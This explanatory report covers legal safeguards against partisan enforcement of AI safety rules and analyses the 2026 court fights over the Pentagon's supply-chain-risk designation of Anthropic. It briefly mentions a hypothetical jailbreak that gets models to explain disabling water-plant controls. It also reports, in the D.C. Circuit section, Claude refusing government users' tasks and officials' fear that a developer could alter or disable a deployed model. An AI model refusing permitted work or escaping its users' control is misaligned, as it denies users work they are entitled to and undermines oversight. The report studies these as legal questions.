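# Keeping enforcement of AI safety rules free of partisan favouritism

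## What impartial enforcement means and which legal tools protect it

Governments have begun to restrict, test and blacklist artificial intelligence (AI) models for safety and national security reasons. Many of the officials who make these decisions are politicians, and most of the others answer to politicians. The companies that build the models lobby, donate, publish essays on policy and sometimes quarrel with ministers in public. Enforcement is impartial when none of this affects how officials apply a safety rule, so two firms in the same position can expect the same treatment regardless of what their executives have said or who they have supported.

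Partisan favouritism means enforcing a rule more harshly or more leniently because of a firm's political views, speech, donations or connections. A firm punished for its politics has lawyers and a reason to sue, but leniency usually draws no complaint, because the favoured firm is content and the public may never learn that an enforcement order was due.

Either way, the official engages in selective enforcement, which means applying a rule to some violators and not to others in the same position. Selective enforcement is often innocent, because an agency with a small staff cannot pursue every breach and may sensibly begin with the largest firms or the worst offences. Distinguishing innocent from partisan enforcement requires a comparator, which is another firm in the same relevant position whose treatment shows whether officials singled out the target.

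Elections should change policy, including safety policy. Richard Pierce's *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) quotes a 1983 opinion in which Justice William Rehnquist called a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise the costs and benefits of its programmes. A new government that relaxes safety testing for every developer is changing policy, whereas one that keeps the tests but waives them for a donor is showing favouritism. Cases are harder to judge when a general rule affects only one firm and everybody knows which one.

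Regulatory capture is different from partisan favouritism. A captured regulator serves the industry it should police, perhaps because of lobbying or the prospect of a job there. In February 1981 a new US Secretary of Transportation reopened a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts, citing the car industry's difficulties. A critic could have called that capture, but it was not partisan favouritism, because any relief would go to every carmaker whatever its politics. Limits on lobbying or on regulators taking industry jobs may help against capture, but they do little to stop a minister from acting on a grudge.

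### Two developers with the same flaw

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each sell a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Government testers find that the same trick makes both models explain how to disable the controls of a water-treatment plant. Alder's chief executive has spent the year criticizing the administration's AI policy, while Birch's has raised money for the president. The agency orders Alder to withdraw its model within 48 hours, citing national security, but phones Birch privately and gives it three months to fix the problem.

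The flaw is real, so the order against Alder may be justified on its own. There may also be an innocent reason for treating the two companies differently. Alder might have ten times as many users, or Birch might already have been working on a repair. Four questions help to distinguish suspicion of favouritism from proof.

1. **Did the government publish its criteria beforehand?** An official who wrote down in January what level of risk triggers a withdrawal has less room in June to invent a level that catches only Alder.
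2. **Did it treat comparators alike?** Birch is the comparator, provided that its users, its safeguards and its response to the warning are close enough to Alder's.
3. **Did it give its reasons at the time?** Once a lawsuit begins, lawyers can compose a respectable reason for almost anything.
4. **Could an independent body review the decision soon enough to matter?** If Alder loses its customers in a month, a judgment two years later repairs little.

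The answers measure how much room an official had for favouritism. Showing that the official used that room takes separate evidence, because a careful official can pick the target first and then publish criteria and write polished reasons.

### Why AI safety rules attract the suspicion

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a rule about those models is close to a rule about named firms. A company trying to show that it was treated unequally may find only one or two similar firms to compare itself with, or none.

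The thresholds are also vague. Officials can check lead in drinking water against a numerical limit, but they have to use judgment to decide whether a risk of catastrophic misuse is unacceptable. *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024) makes a similar complaint about the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 42-page guide from the US standards agency with hundreds of recommendations, which it calls "so broad it's impossible to comply with". Officials can use voluntary advice against developers once a statute adopts it as a standard, as a Colorado law had done by then. The essay saw a progressive cultural agenda behind the guide, and critics on the American right usually express the worry this way, describing safety rules as a cover for ideology. Whether or not that reading is right, if every developer is in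 breach of something, officials can choose whom to charge.

People on the left fear that officials will use safety and security powers against companies that criticise them. The issue reached the courts after the Pentagon designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding under procurement law that lets an agency exclude a supplier as a security risk. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that national security is not a "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

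Secrecy and haste make either fear harder to dispel. An agency that has learned how to make a model help with a pathogen should not publish the method, so outsiders must take its finding on trust. The agency also cannot always wait, because a developer cannot recall a model's files once they are on the internet. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) warns that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. These are legitimate reasons to act quickly and in private, but doing so removes the record in which an outsider might detect a grudge.

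A language model produces text, some of it about politics. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, probably covers a model's algorithms and the text people make with it, but not the model's weights (the learned numbers inside it) or the model itself as a speaker. If so, requiring approval before release would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it is published. They expect courts to allow such a requirement if it has proper procedural safeguards. The law is unsettled. The best-known dispute over software as speech, about an encryption program called Snuffle, ended before the Supreme Court could rule. Enforcement also raises a practical problem, because an official who checks a model's answers for danger will also see its answers about the president.

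### Rules made in advance, and reasons for them

In the United States, the starting point is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies act. To make, amend or repeal a rule, an agency publishes a notice of its proposal, takes public comments, and issues the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Pierce recounts that courts have also required the notice to foreshadow the final rule and disclose the data behind it, and the final statement to answer well-supported criticism. Companies in the European Union have a separate set of procedural rights against the European Commission.

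Alder and Birch value this procedure because the agency would have to settle what counts as a dangerous flaw before it knew whose model had one. But the procedure is slow. The airbag rule went through about sixty notices from the late 1960s to the early 1980s, as successive secretaries adopted, suspended, revived and dropped it. An agency that already holds a broad power may also skip rulemaking and issue an order to one firm.

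American law's main test of official reasoning comes from a case about airbags. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that airbags and automatic belts could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981 it dropped the rule requiring carmakers to install one or the other. It explained that carmakers now planned to fit automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, that owners could easily detach most of these belts, and that the industry would spend about $1 billion for little gain. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the agency because it had failed to consider an alternative to outright repeal and had relied on a finding that did not fit its own evidence.

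Under this arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court asks whether the agency examined the relevant data and drew a rational connection between the facts and its choice. The agency loses if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its evidence or that no expert could plausibly hold. Congress is very unlikely to have meant a safety agency to consider a chief executive's donations. Judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. They also may not supply a reason that the agency failed to give, so an agency that acts first and explains later is at a disadvantage in court. The standard is the same whether the agency tightens a rule or loosens it, so officials who want to help a friend by repealing a rule must justify the repeal.

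Pierce is not confident that the test will keep its strength. The APA's text demands little, and the last Supreme Court precedent before Congress passed it, from 1935, upheld official action on a merely conceivable justification. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote as an appeals judge in 2008 that the duty to disclose data "cannot be squared with the text". But in a unanimous 2025 decision, the Supreme Court relied on the duty to explain a change of position.

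A larger gap already exists, because the Supreme Court has held that the APA does not bind the president, who is not an agency. By one count, 137 statutes let the president act directly. If the order to Alder came from the White House, many of these protections would not apply unless an agency then took some reviewable step to carry it out.

### Reasons that are not the real ones

An agency may also explain its decision clearly but give a reason that is not the real one. Lawyers call this pretext. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), about a plan to ask people on the 2020 census whether they were citizens. The Secretary of Commerce said he was answering a request from the Justice Department, which wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. More than 12,000 pages of internal papers contradicted this. He had begun work on the question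 about a week after taking office. His policy director did not know why he wanted it and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". Staff tried to get a request from two other government offices before the Secretary approached the Attorney General. They then helped with the Justice Department's letter requesting the question.

The Court called the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back to the agency. It did not hold that asking about citizenship was unlawful, and it kept the ruling narrow. Judges ordinarily consider only the explanation the agency gave at the time and the record behind it. They may not strike down a policy merely because politics influenced it or because officials had other, unstated reasons. Judges may examine officials' motives only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior".

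Justice Clarence Thomas, with two colleagues, thought even this too generous. He wrote that political opponents can accuse any administration of pretext, and that courts that credit such charges on thin evidence will be overwhelmed by them. He has a point, because the accusation is easy to make. But the census challengers had the government's internal papers, which they obtained only because its first record was incomplete and the court made it produce the rest. A developer may never obtain such papers if the file is classified.

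### Punishment for speech

A firm that believes an agency is punishing it for what it said can bring a retaliation claim under the First Amendment. The district court in the Anthropic case set out the usual three elements: the firm engaged in protected speech, the government's action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and the speech was a substantial motivating factor in the action. If the firm shows all three, the government must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway, not merely that it could have.

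The shift of burden comes from a line of cases that the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Hartman v. Moore* (2006). The dispute began when William Moore, whose company's machines read several lines of an address at once, lobbied Congress against the Postal Service's plan to use nine-digit zip codes and simpler scanners. The Service eventually adopted his kind of technology but gave the order, worth at least $250 million, to a competitor. Postal inspectors then investigated him, and prosecutors charged him in 1988. After six weeks of trial, the judge acquitted him for a "complete lack of direct evidence".

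Moore sued the inspectors for retaliation. The Court used his case to make claims of retaliatory prosecution harder to win, by requiring plaintiffs to prove that the prosecutor lacked probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for the charge. It did so because the official with the grudge and the official who brings the charge are different people. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that this would stop only baseless prosecutions and leave vengeful officials free whenever they could find just enough evidence to charge. About seventeen years after the acquittal, the courts were still deciding what Moore had to plead, which is a poor answer to the fourth question.

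Most AI enforcement is administrative, so Alder would normally face the ordinary test. The agency would point to the flaw and argue that it would have acted whatever Alder's chief executive had said. Alder's best reply would be to point to Birch. If the agency found the same flaw in that friendly firm's model and only telephoned, its claim that it would have acted anyway looks weak. Hostile remarks from officials may not be enough to win. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), as the district court describes it, an appeals court found such remarks in a sheet of talking points insufficient, because the government had a legitimate security rationale and would have issued the order regardless. Courts also give the government more latitude as an employer or customer than as a regulator, weighing its administrative needs against the speaker's rights. AI developers often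 supply the government, so lawyers will argue over whether it was acting as a customer or a regulator.

Officials can also hurt an AI developer indirectly, by pressuring the cloud providers, investors and customers it depends on, many of whom have regulators of their own. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of pressuring its insurers. By the group's account, she told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that her department would care less about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The justices, taking those allegations as true, held unanimously that they described a violation of the First Amendment. Some of the insurance was illegal, but this did not protect her. The alleged bargain combined both kinds of favouritism, because it offered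 the insurers leniency in return for helping to punish the group for its speech.

Officials remain free to criticise, but courts must separate attempts to "convince" from attempts to "coerce", as the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) puts it. That distinction is hard to draw when the speaker can open an investigation. The NRA also did not get damages from Vullo as a result of the Supreme Court's ruling. When the case returned to the lower court, the court granted her qualified immunity, which shields officials from personal liability unless the law was already clear, as Mealey's reported in *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to take the case again in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's page on *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2026).

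### Notice and a hearing

Due process under the Fifth Amendment governs what the government must do before it takes something away. A company first has to show that it has lost a protected interest. Damage to its reputation is not enough; it must usually also lose a benefit to which it has a legal right, a combination lawyers call "stigma-plus". In August 2026 a federal appeals court found both in the case of Hesai, which the government had publicly listed as a "Chinese military company", making it ineligible for certain contracts. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers who want an approval scheme for AI models to define a developer's entitlement to build a model, including when that entitlement begins.

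The court then weighs the company's interest, the risk of error under the procedure used and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing them. Unless the matter is urgent, the government must give the company notice and a chance to object before the loss becomes final, so most of the argument in AI cases will be about urgency. A flaw that lets anyone attack a water plant sounds urgent enough to excuse a 48-hour order, but Alder's lawyers could challenge that urgency by showing that Birch got three months.

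### Where the protection runs out

Nobody can easily challenge an agency's decision not to enforce a rule, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they have no power to review such decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion* explains that when an agency acts against someone, a court can at least check whether the action was within the agency's legal powers. A decision not to act gives the court less to review, and it resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which belongs to the executive. The Court went further in a 1987 railway case, cited in the law review article *Law Enforcement as Political Question*, saying that a refusal to prosecute "cannot be the subject of judicial review".

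If the agency had repealed its safety rule to please Birch, *State Farm* would have required it to give reasons, but it probably owes none for leaving the rule in place and not enforcing it. Challengers can overcome the presumption where Congress has written enforcement guidelines into the statute, so the wording of the AI bills now before Congress matters somewhat.

Criminal defendants who claim that prosecutors singled them out face a different obstacle, which is getting evidence. In a case about race, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) that a defendant must produce credible evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of other races and did not. The defendant needs this evidence before obtaining the government's files, where such evidence would probably be. The Court reasonably wanted to protect prosecutors from speculative demands for their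 files. But a defendant in a drug case can at least search public court records for comparable cases. A frontier developer has perhaps four or five rivals, and the government may keep the test results on all of them secret.

Deference, the practice of accepting an agency's judgment, is strongest on national security, but it has limits. The Supreme Court wrote in 2010 that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role", and judges do not defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment. Judges are less able to second-guess an agency on whether a particular model is dangerous, but they can compare the stated danger with the government's own conduct. An agency that calls Alder's model an intolerable threat while negotiating to buy it will have trouble in court. If the agency behaves consistently and classifies its evidence, a judge has little to test, and the record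 of the call to Birch stays in the agency's files.

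## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

Early in 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, while a divided appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon had rejected Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Unusually for a national security case, the government filed its whole administrative record on the public docket in California, so outsiders can compare officials' stated reasons with their posts and emails.

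### From contract dispute to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of general-purpose models, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign of distrust in the government's earlier dealings with Anthropic. Officials gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which it might identify a target and launch a strike by itself.

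In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous strikes reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

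On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He also said publicly that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

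Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. He warned that he might instead obtain Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what national security requires. On February 26 Amodei replied in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

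At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" that had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the department. He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer airline passengers' emails.

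Agencies including the Treasury, the government's personnel office and the housing finance regulator complied within hours or days. The formal paperwork came afterwards. On March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page memorandum describing the risk. On March 3, Hegseth signed determinations under two statutes, and Anthropic received notices the next day. In its opening brief in Washington, Anthropic (2026) said that it did not receive the determination under the second statute until March 19.

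### Two statutes and two lawsuits

Congress passed the first statute, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, because it feared that global supply chains had exposed military systems to attack. It passed the second, section 4713 of title 41, as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under both, the official must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

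Officials had rarely used these powers. Lawfare found only one publicly reported case, a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, and no known designation of an American company. The table shows the differences that mattered in court, based on Lin's judgment and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
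|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not in the statute | Yes, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
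| Reviewing court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Outcome | Lin set the designation aside on August 27 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on September 25 |

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the two posts and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. The government appealed, and the parties later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

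The D.C. Circuit was less receptive, refusing on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, though it agreed to do so quickly. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The order described a refusal by Anthropic as the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). All three judges joined the order, including the one who later dissented.

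### How Judge Lin found retaliation

In her final judgment, Judge Lin considered the two posts and the section 3252 designation together. The government argued that Anthropic's statements did not meet the first element of retaliation, protected speech, because they were part of a contract negotiation. Lin answered that Amodei had been debating the proper limits on the government's use of frontier AI, and that those limits are a public question even when they are also a contract term. She cited a 2018 Supreme Court decision on public-sector unions that treated bargaining over state workers' benefits as a matter of great public concern.

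The government did not dispute the second element, that its actions would deter an ordinary speaker. Over a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its Pentagon-related revenue if the measures took full effect. Trade associations told the court that other contractors feared the same treatment.

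The parties disputed the government's motive. Lin relied on officials' words and the timing of the penalties. Hegseth had written of "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology". He and Trump announced the penalties a day after Amodei's public statement and before the formal process had begun. Lin thought this made little sense except as a way to make an example of the company. Michael then wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had been acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", a reason officials seldom put in writing.

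Her reading of Trump's "strong-arm" is open to doubt. She took it to mean public pressure, because the private negotiations had been polite. But Trump complained in the same sentence that Anthropic wanted to force the department "to obey their Terms of Service", and Hegseth complained that it sought "veto power" over military operations. Both complaints were about the contract, which makes the posts better evidence of a mixed motive than of a purely retaliatory one. Much therefore depended on whether the government would have taken the same actions if Anthropic had refused the clause without public comment.

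The government said it would have designated Anthropic anyway. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and that it had acted only when Anthropic turned down the clause. Lin was not persuaded. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, and she found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute had reached the press. She also reasoned that if Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed, as the government argued in court, signing would not have prevented the designation. This last reason is weaker than the others, because Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 implied that signing would have prevented it.

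Government lawyers also asked for the leeway that courts give the state when it acts as a customer. Lin refused, because the two posts went far beyond choosing a supplier. Trump had cut Anthropic off from agencies with no role in national security, and Hegseth had told private companies not to deal with it at all. She added that the government would lose even under the more lenient test. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and he would not answer yes or no.

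### The memorandum and the claim of danger

Michael's four pages were the only analysis behind the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He did not explain how Anthropic could do this. The company gave the court sworn evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. An installed model does not change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

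The government then changed its account. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his second declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk that a future version might contain something harmful. By the summer the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin found that officials could cite no basis for their distrust except the company's questions and its public criticism.

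She also compared the alleged fear with what officials did. Three days before the posts, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act. That threat alone does not refute the fear, because a government can need a product and still distrust its maker. But an official who thought Anthropic might poison its software would have had little reason to force the company to keep supplying it.

On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, which it was deploying for cyber defence, and news reports in the court record described the National Security Agency as already using it. (In June the Commerce Department issued an export order that took two Anthropic models offline.)

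The March 4 email weakens both sides' cases. It makes the sabotage claim very hard to believe, since an agency wouldn't sign a contract with a suspected saboteur just because the wording had improved. But it also suggests that the Pentagon wanted a deal and may have used the designation as leverage. The government argued along these lines that an agency bent on punishing speech would have stopped negotiating. Lin replied that officials might well have punished the company in public and then quietly made a deal. Both accounts fit the dates, but neither fits the reason Hegseth formally gave, that Anthropic's products threatened national security.

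### Notice, procedure and pretext

Lin held that the government had also denied Anthropic due process. Trump and Hegseth had barred the company from work it had a right to compete for and damaged its reputation, without telling it the factual grounds or letting it respond. The government showed no emergency, and Lin thought a hearing would have been useful because Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about the company's access to installed models. Secrecy did not justify skipping these steps either, since the government later published the record.

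Hegseth had also skipped the safeguards in the statute. He declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered any. His six identical letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of alternatives required by law. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He explained that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but nobody had amended the regulation. An assessment by an official outside the negotiations would have separated the judgment about danger from the dispute over terms, though it would not have guaranteed impartiality.

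Lin held that an open disagreement about contract terms is not a supply-chain risk under section 3252, because Congress aimed the statute at adversaries who covertly tamper with systems. A supplier does not become such an adversary by asking hard questions or insisting on its terms.

She also found that the designation was arbitrary and capricious and that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael wrote the justification on Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The government cited a 2022 Supreme Court case in which an official had also preferred an outcome in advance, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering. The government admitted that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the order against other companies' dealings with Anthropic, and it did not try to defend the order.

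Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points, rejecting its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruling for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She also repeated that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), observers expected the government to appeal.

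### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under section 4713.

Katsas's argument depends on the broader definition in Section 4713, which covers "any person", not only an adversary, who may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Katsas accepted Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, a developer creates a supply-chain risk, even without deceiving anyone, if it trains its model to refuse a task and then sells the model to a customer who needs that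 task done.

As evidence, Katsas cited how Anthropic builds Claude. The company trains the model to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and has blocked it from certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. He wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". There had also been a dispute over the January military operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny says that, according to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the use of its technology in the operation. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

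Lin knew of such incidents but gave them little weight. The refusals cited to her had occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the military operation. Lin also found that the two disputed limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

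Katsas replied that Anthropic's lack of a "kill switch" did not settle the matter, because the company shapes each new version through training and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". At the May hearing he had said that AI "three months from now will be totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military buyer does have to worry about the next model as well as the present one. But the Pentagon decides when to install it and tests it first, and Lin noted that officials had offered no evidence that the tests would fail.

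Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety. He found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion, because the Pentagon had acted on the company's refusal of "a contract term that the Department deemed essential". Anthropic's due process claim failed too, because Katsas thought the matter urgent enough for the Pentagon to act first and hear the company's objections later. The Pentagon had sent its supporting materials on March 19, considered Anthropic's response and refused to reconsider on June 3. Even if the Pentagon should have given advance notice, he thought the error was harmless, because it had since considered the company's objections and rejected them.

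### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have read section 4713 more narrowly. Lawyers often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the specific words before it. "Manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so in her view it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. As Bot Mutiny quotes her, Congress did not mean the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. At the hearing, she had already said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

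The words "any person" support Katsas's reading, as does the list's mention of extracting data, which need not be malicious. Henderson has the stronger argument about consequences. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and "being designated a national security threat". Every developer of frontier models trains them to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, nearly all of these developers meet the definition, and the Secretary, rather than the statute, determines which of them to exclude. This creates more opportunity for selective enforcement.

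The judges did not divide along party lines. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes that Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson.

### Statute, record or deference

The judges disagreed over the definition because they were applying different statutes. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which is narrower than the law his court was applying. A company can be a supply-chain risk under one law and not the other, so both judges could be right.

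The two courts also differed on procedure partly because they had different records. By September, Anthropic and the Pentagon had finished exchanging arguments, and the D.C. Circuit used that exchange to excuse the lack of earlier notice. Lin was reviewing posts and a designation that took effect before Anthropic had heard the grounds. The courts also disagreed about the value of a late hearing. In the August case about Hesai's listing, a different D.C. Circuit panel had declined to presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference, and Lin followed that case. Katsas thought Anthropic's failure in the later exchange showed that an earlier hearing would not have helped it, although by then Hegseth had publicly called his decision "final" and would have had to reverse himself.

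Deference explains more of the disagreement between Lin and Katsas over urgency and evidence. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference on national security, but wanted it to state some basis for its fear. Katsas treated weighing a new technology's risks as the Secretary's responsibility. Katsas's view of the urgency is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's timetable. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and the department gave its own staff 180 days to remove it. Replacing software in working military systems takes time, so a slow removal does not prove that the danger was invented, but it suggests that the Pentagon could have given Anthropic a week to respond.

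The First Amendment rulings conflict more directly, since they depend on the factual question of whether the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal of the clause or to its criticism of the government. The two lawsuits did, however, cover different acts. Lin was judging the posts, including their insults and their ban on dealings with private companies, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing one procurement exclusion. Anthropic's refusal can explain that exclusion fairly well, but it cannot explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude or why a contractor could not use it for civilian work.

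The ultimatum supports Katsas, because Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's statement of February 26 and tied it to the clause, but the memorandum supports Lin, because Michael listed both the refusal and the hostility in the press as reasons for the increased risk. If both mattered, the government should have had to prove that the refusal would have led to the designation even without the criticism.

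Some of Anthropic's supporters doubted that its refusal to remove safeguards can be separated from its speech about them. In a brief for Lin's court, the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026) and others argued that the First Amendment protects Claude's safeguards as well as what Anthropic says about them. If that is correct, refusing to remove a safeguard may be a form of protected expression, and a finding that the Pentagon punished only the refusal would not be enough to defeat Anthropic's claim. The government could correctly reply that it need not buy expression it dislikes, but designating a company a supply-chain risk goes further than refusing to buy from it.

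### Whether the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying

The government has a strong case for refusing to rely on Anthropic. A military that builds a model into its operations needs to know that the model will work, and nobody can fully determine what a frontier model will do by inspecting it. At the hearing, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". Anthropic says it trains its values into the model, and it had just told the Pentagon that it considered some lawful military uses unacceptable. Even an official who didn't suspect Anthropic of a plot could reasonably worry about what would happen when an order conflicted with those values.

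After the April order, Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, raised a constitutional point, saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. It argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

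All of this justifies changing suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help with and Lin expressly allowed, but it is less clear why the Pentagon also needed a security designation. Its lawyers said that ordinary procurement powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, since other companies build Claude into what they sell to the military. Katsas found it reasonable for Hegseth to make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining how each contractor used Claude.

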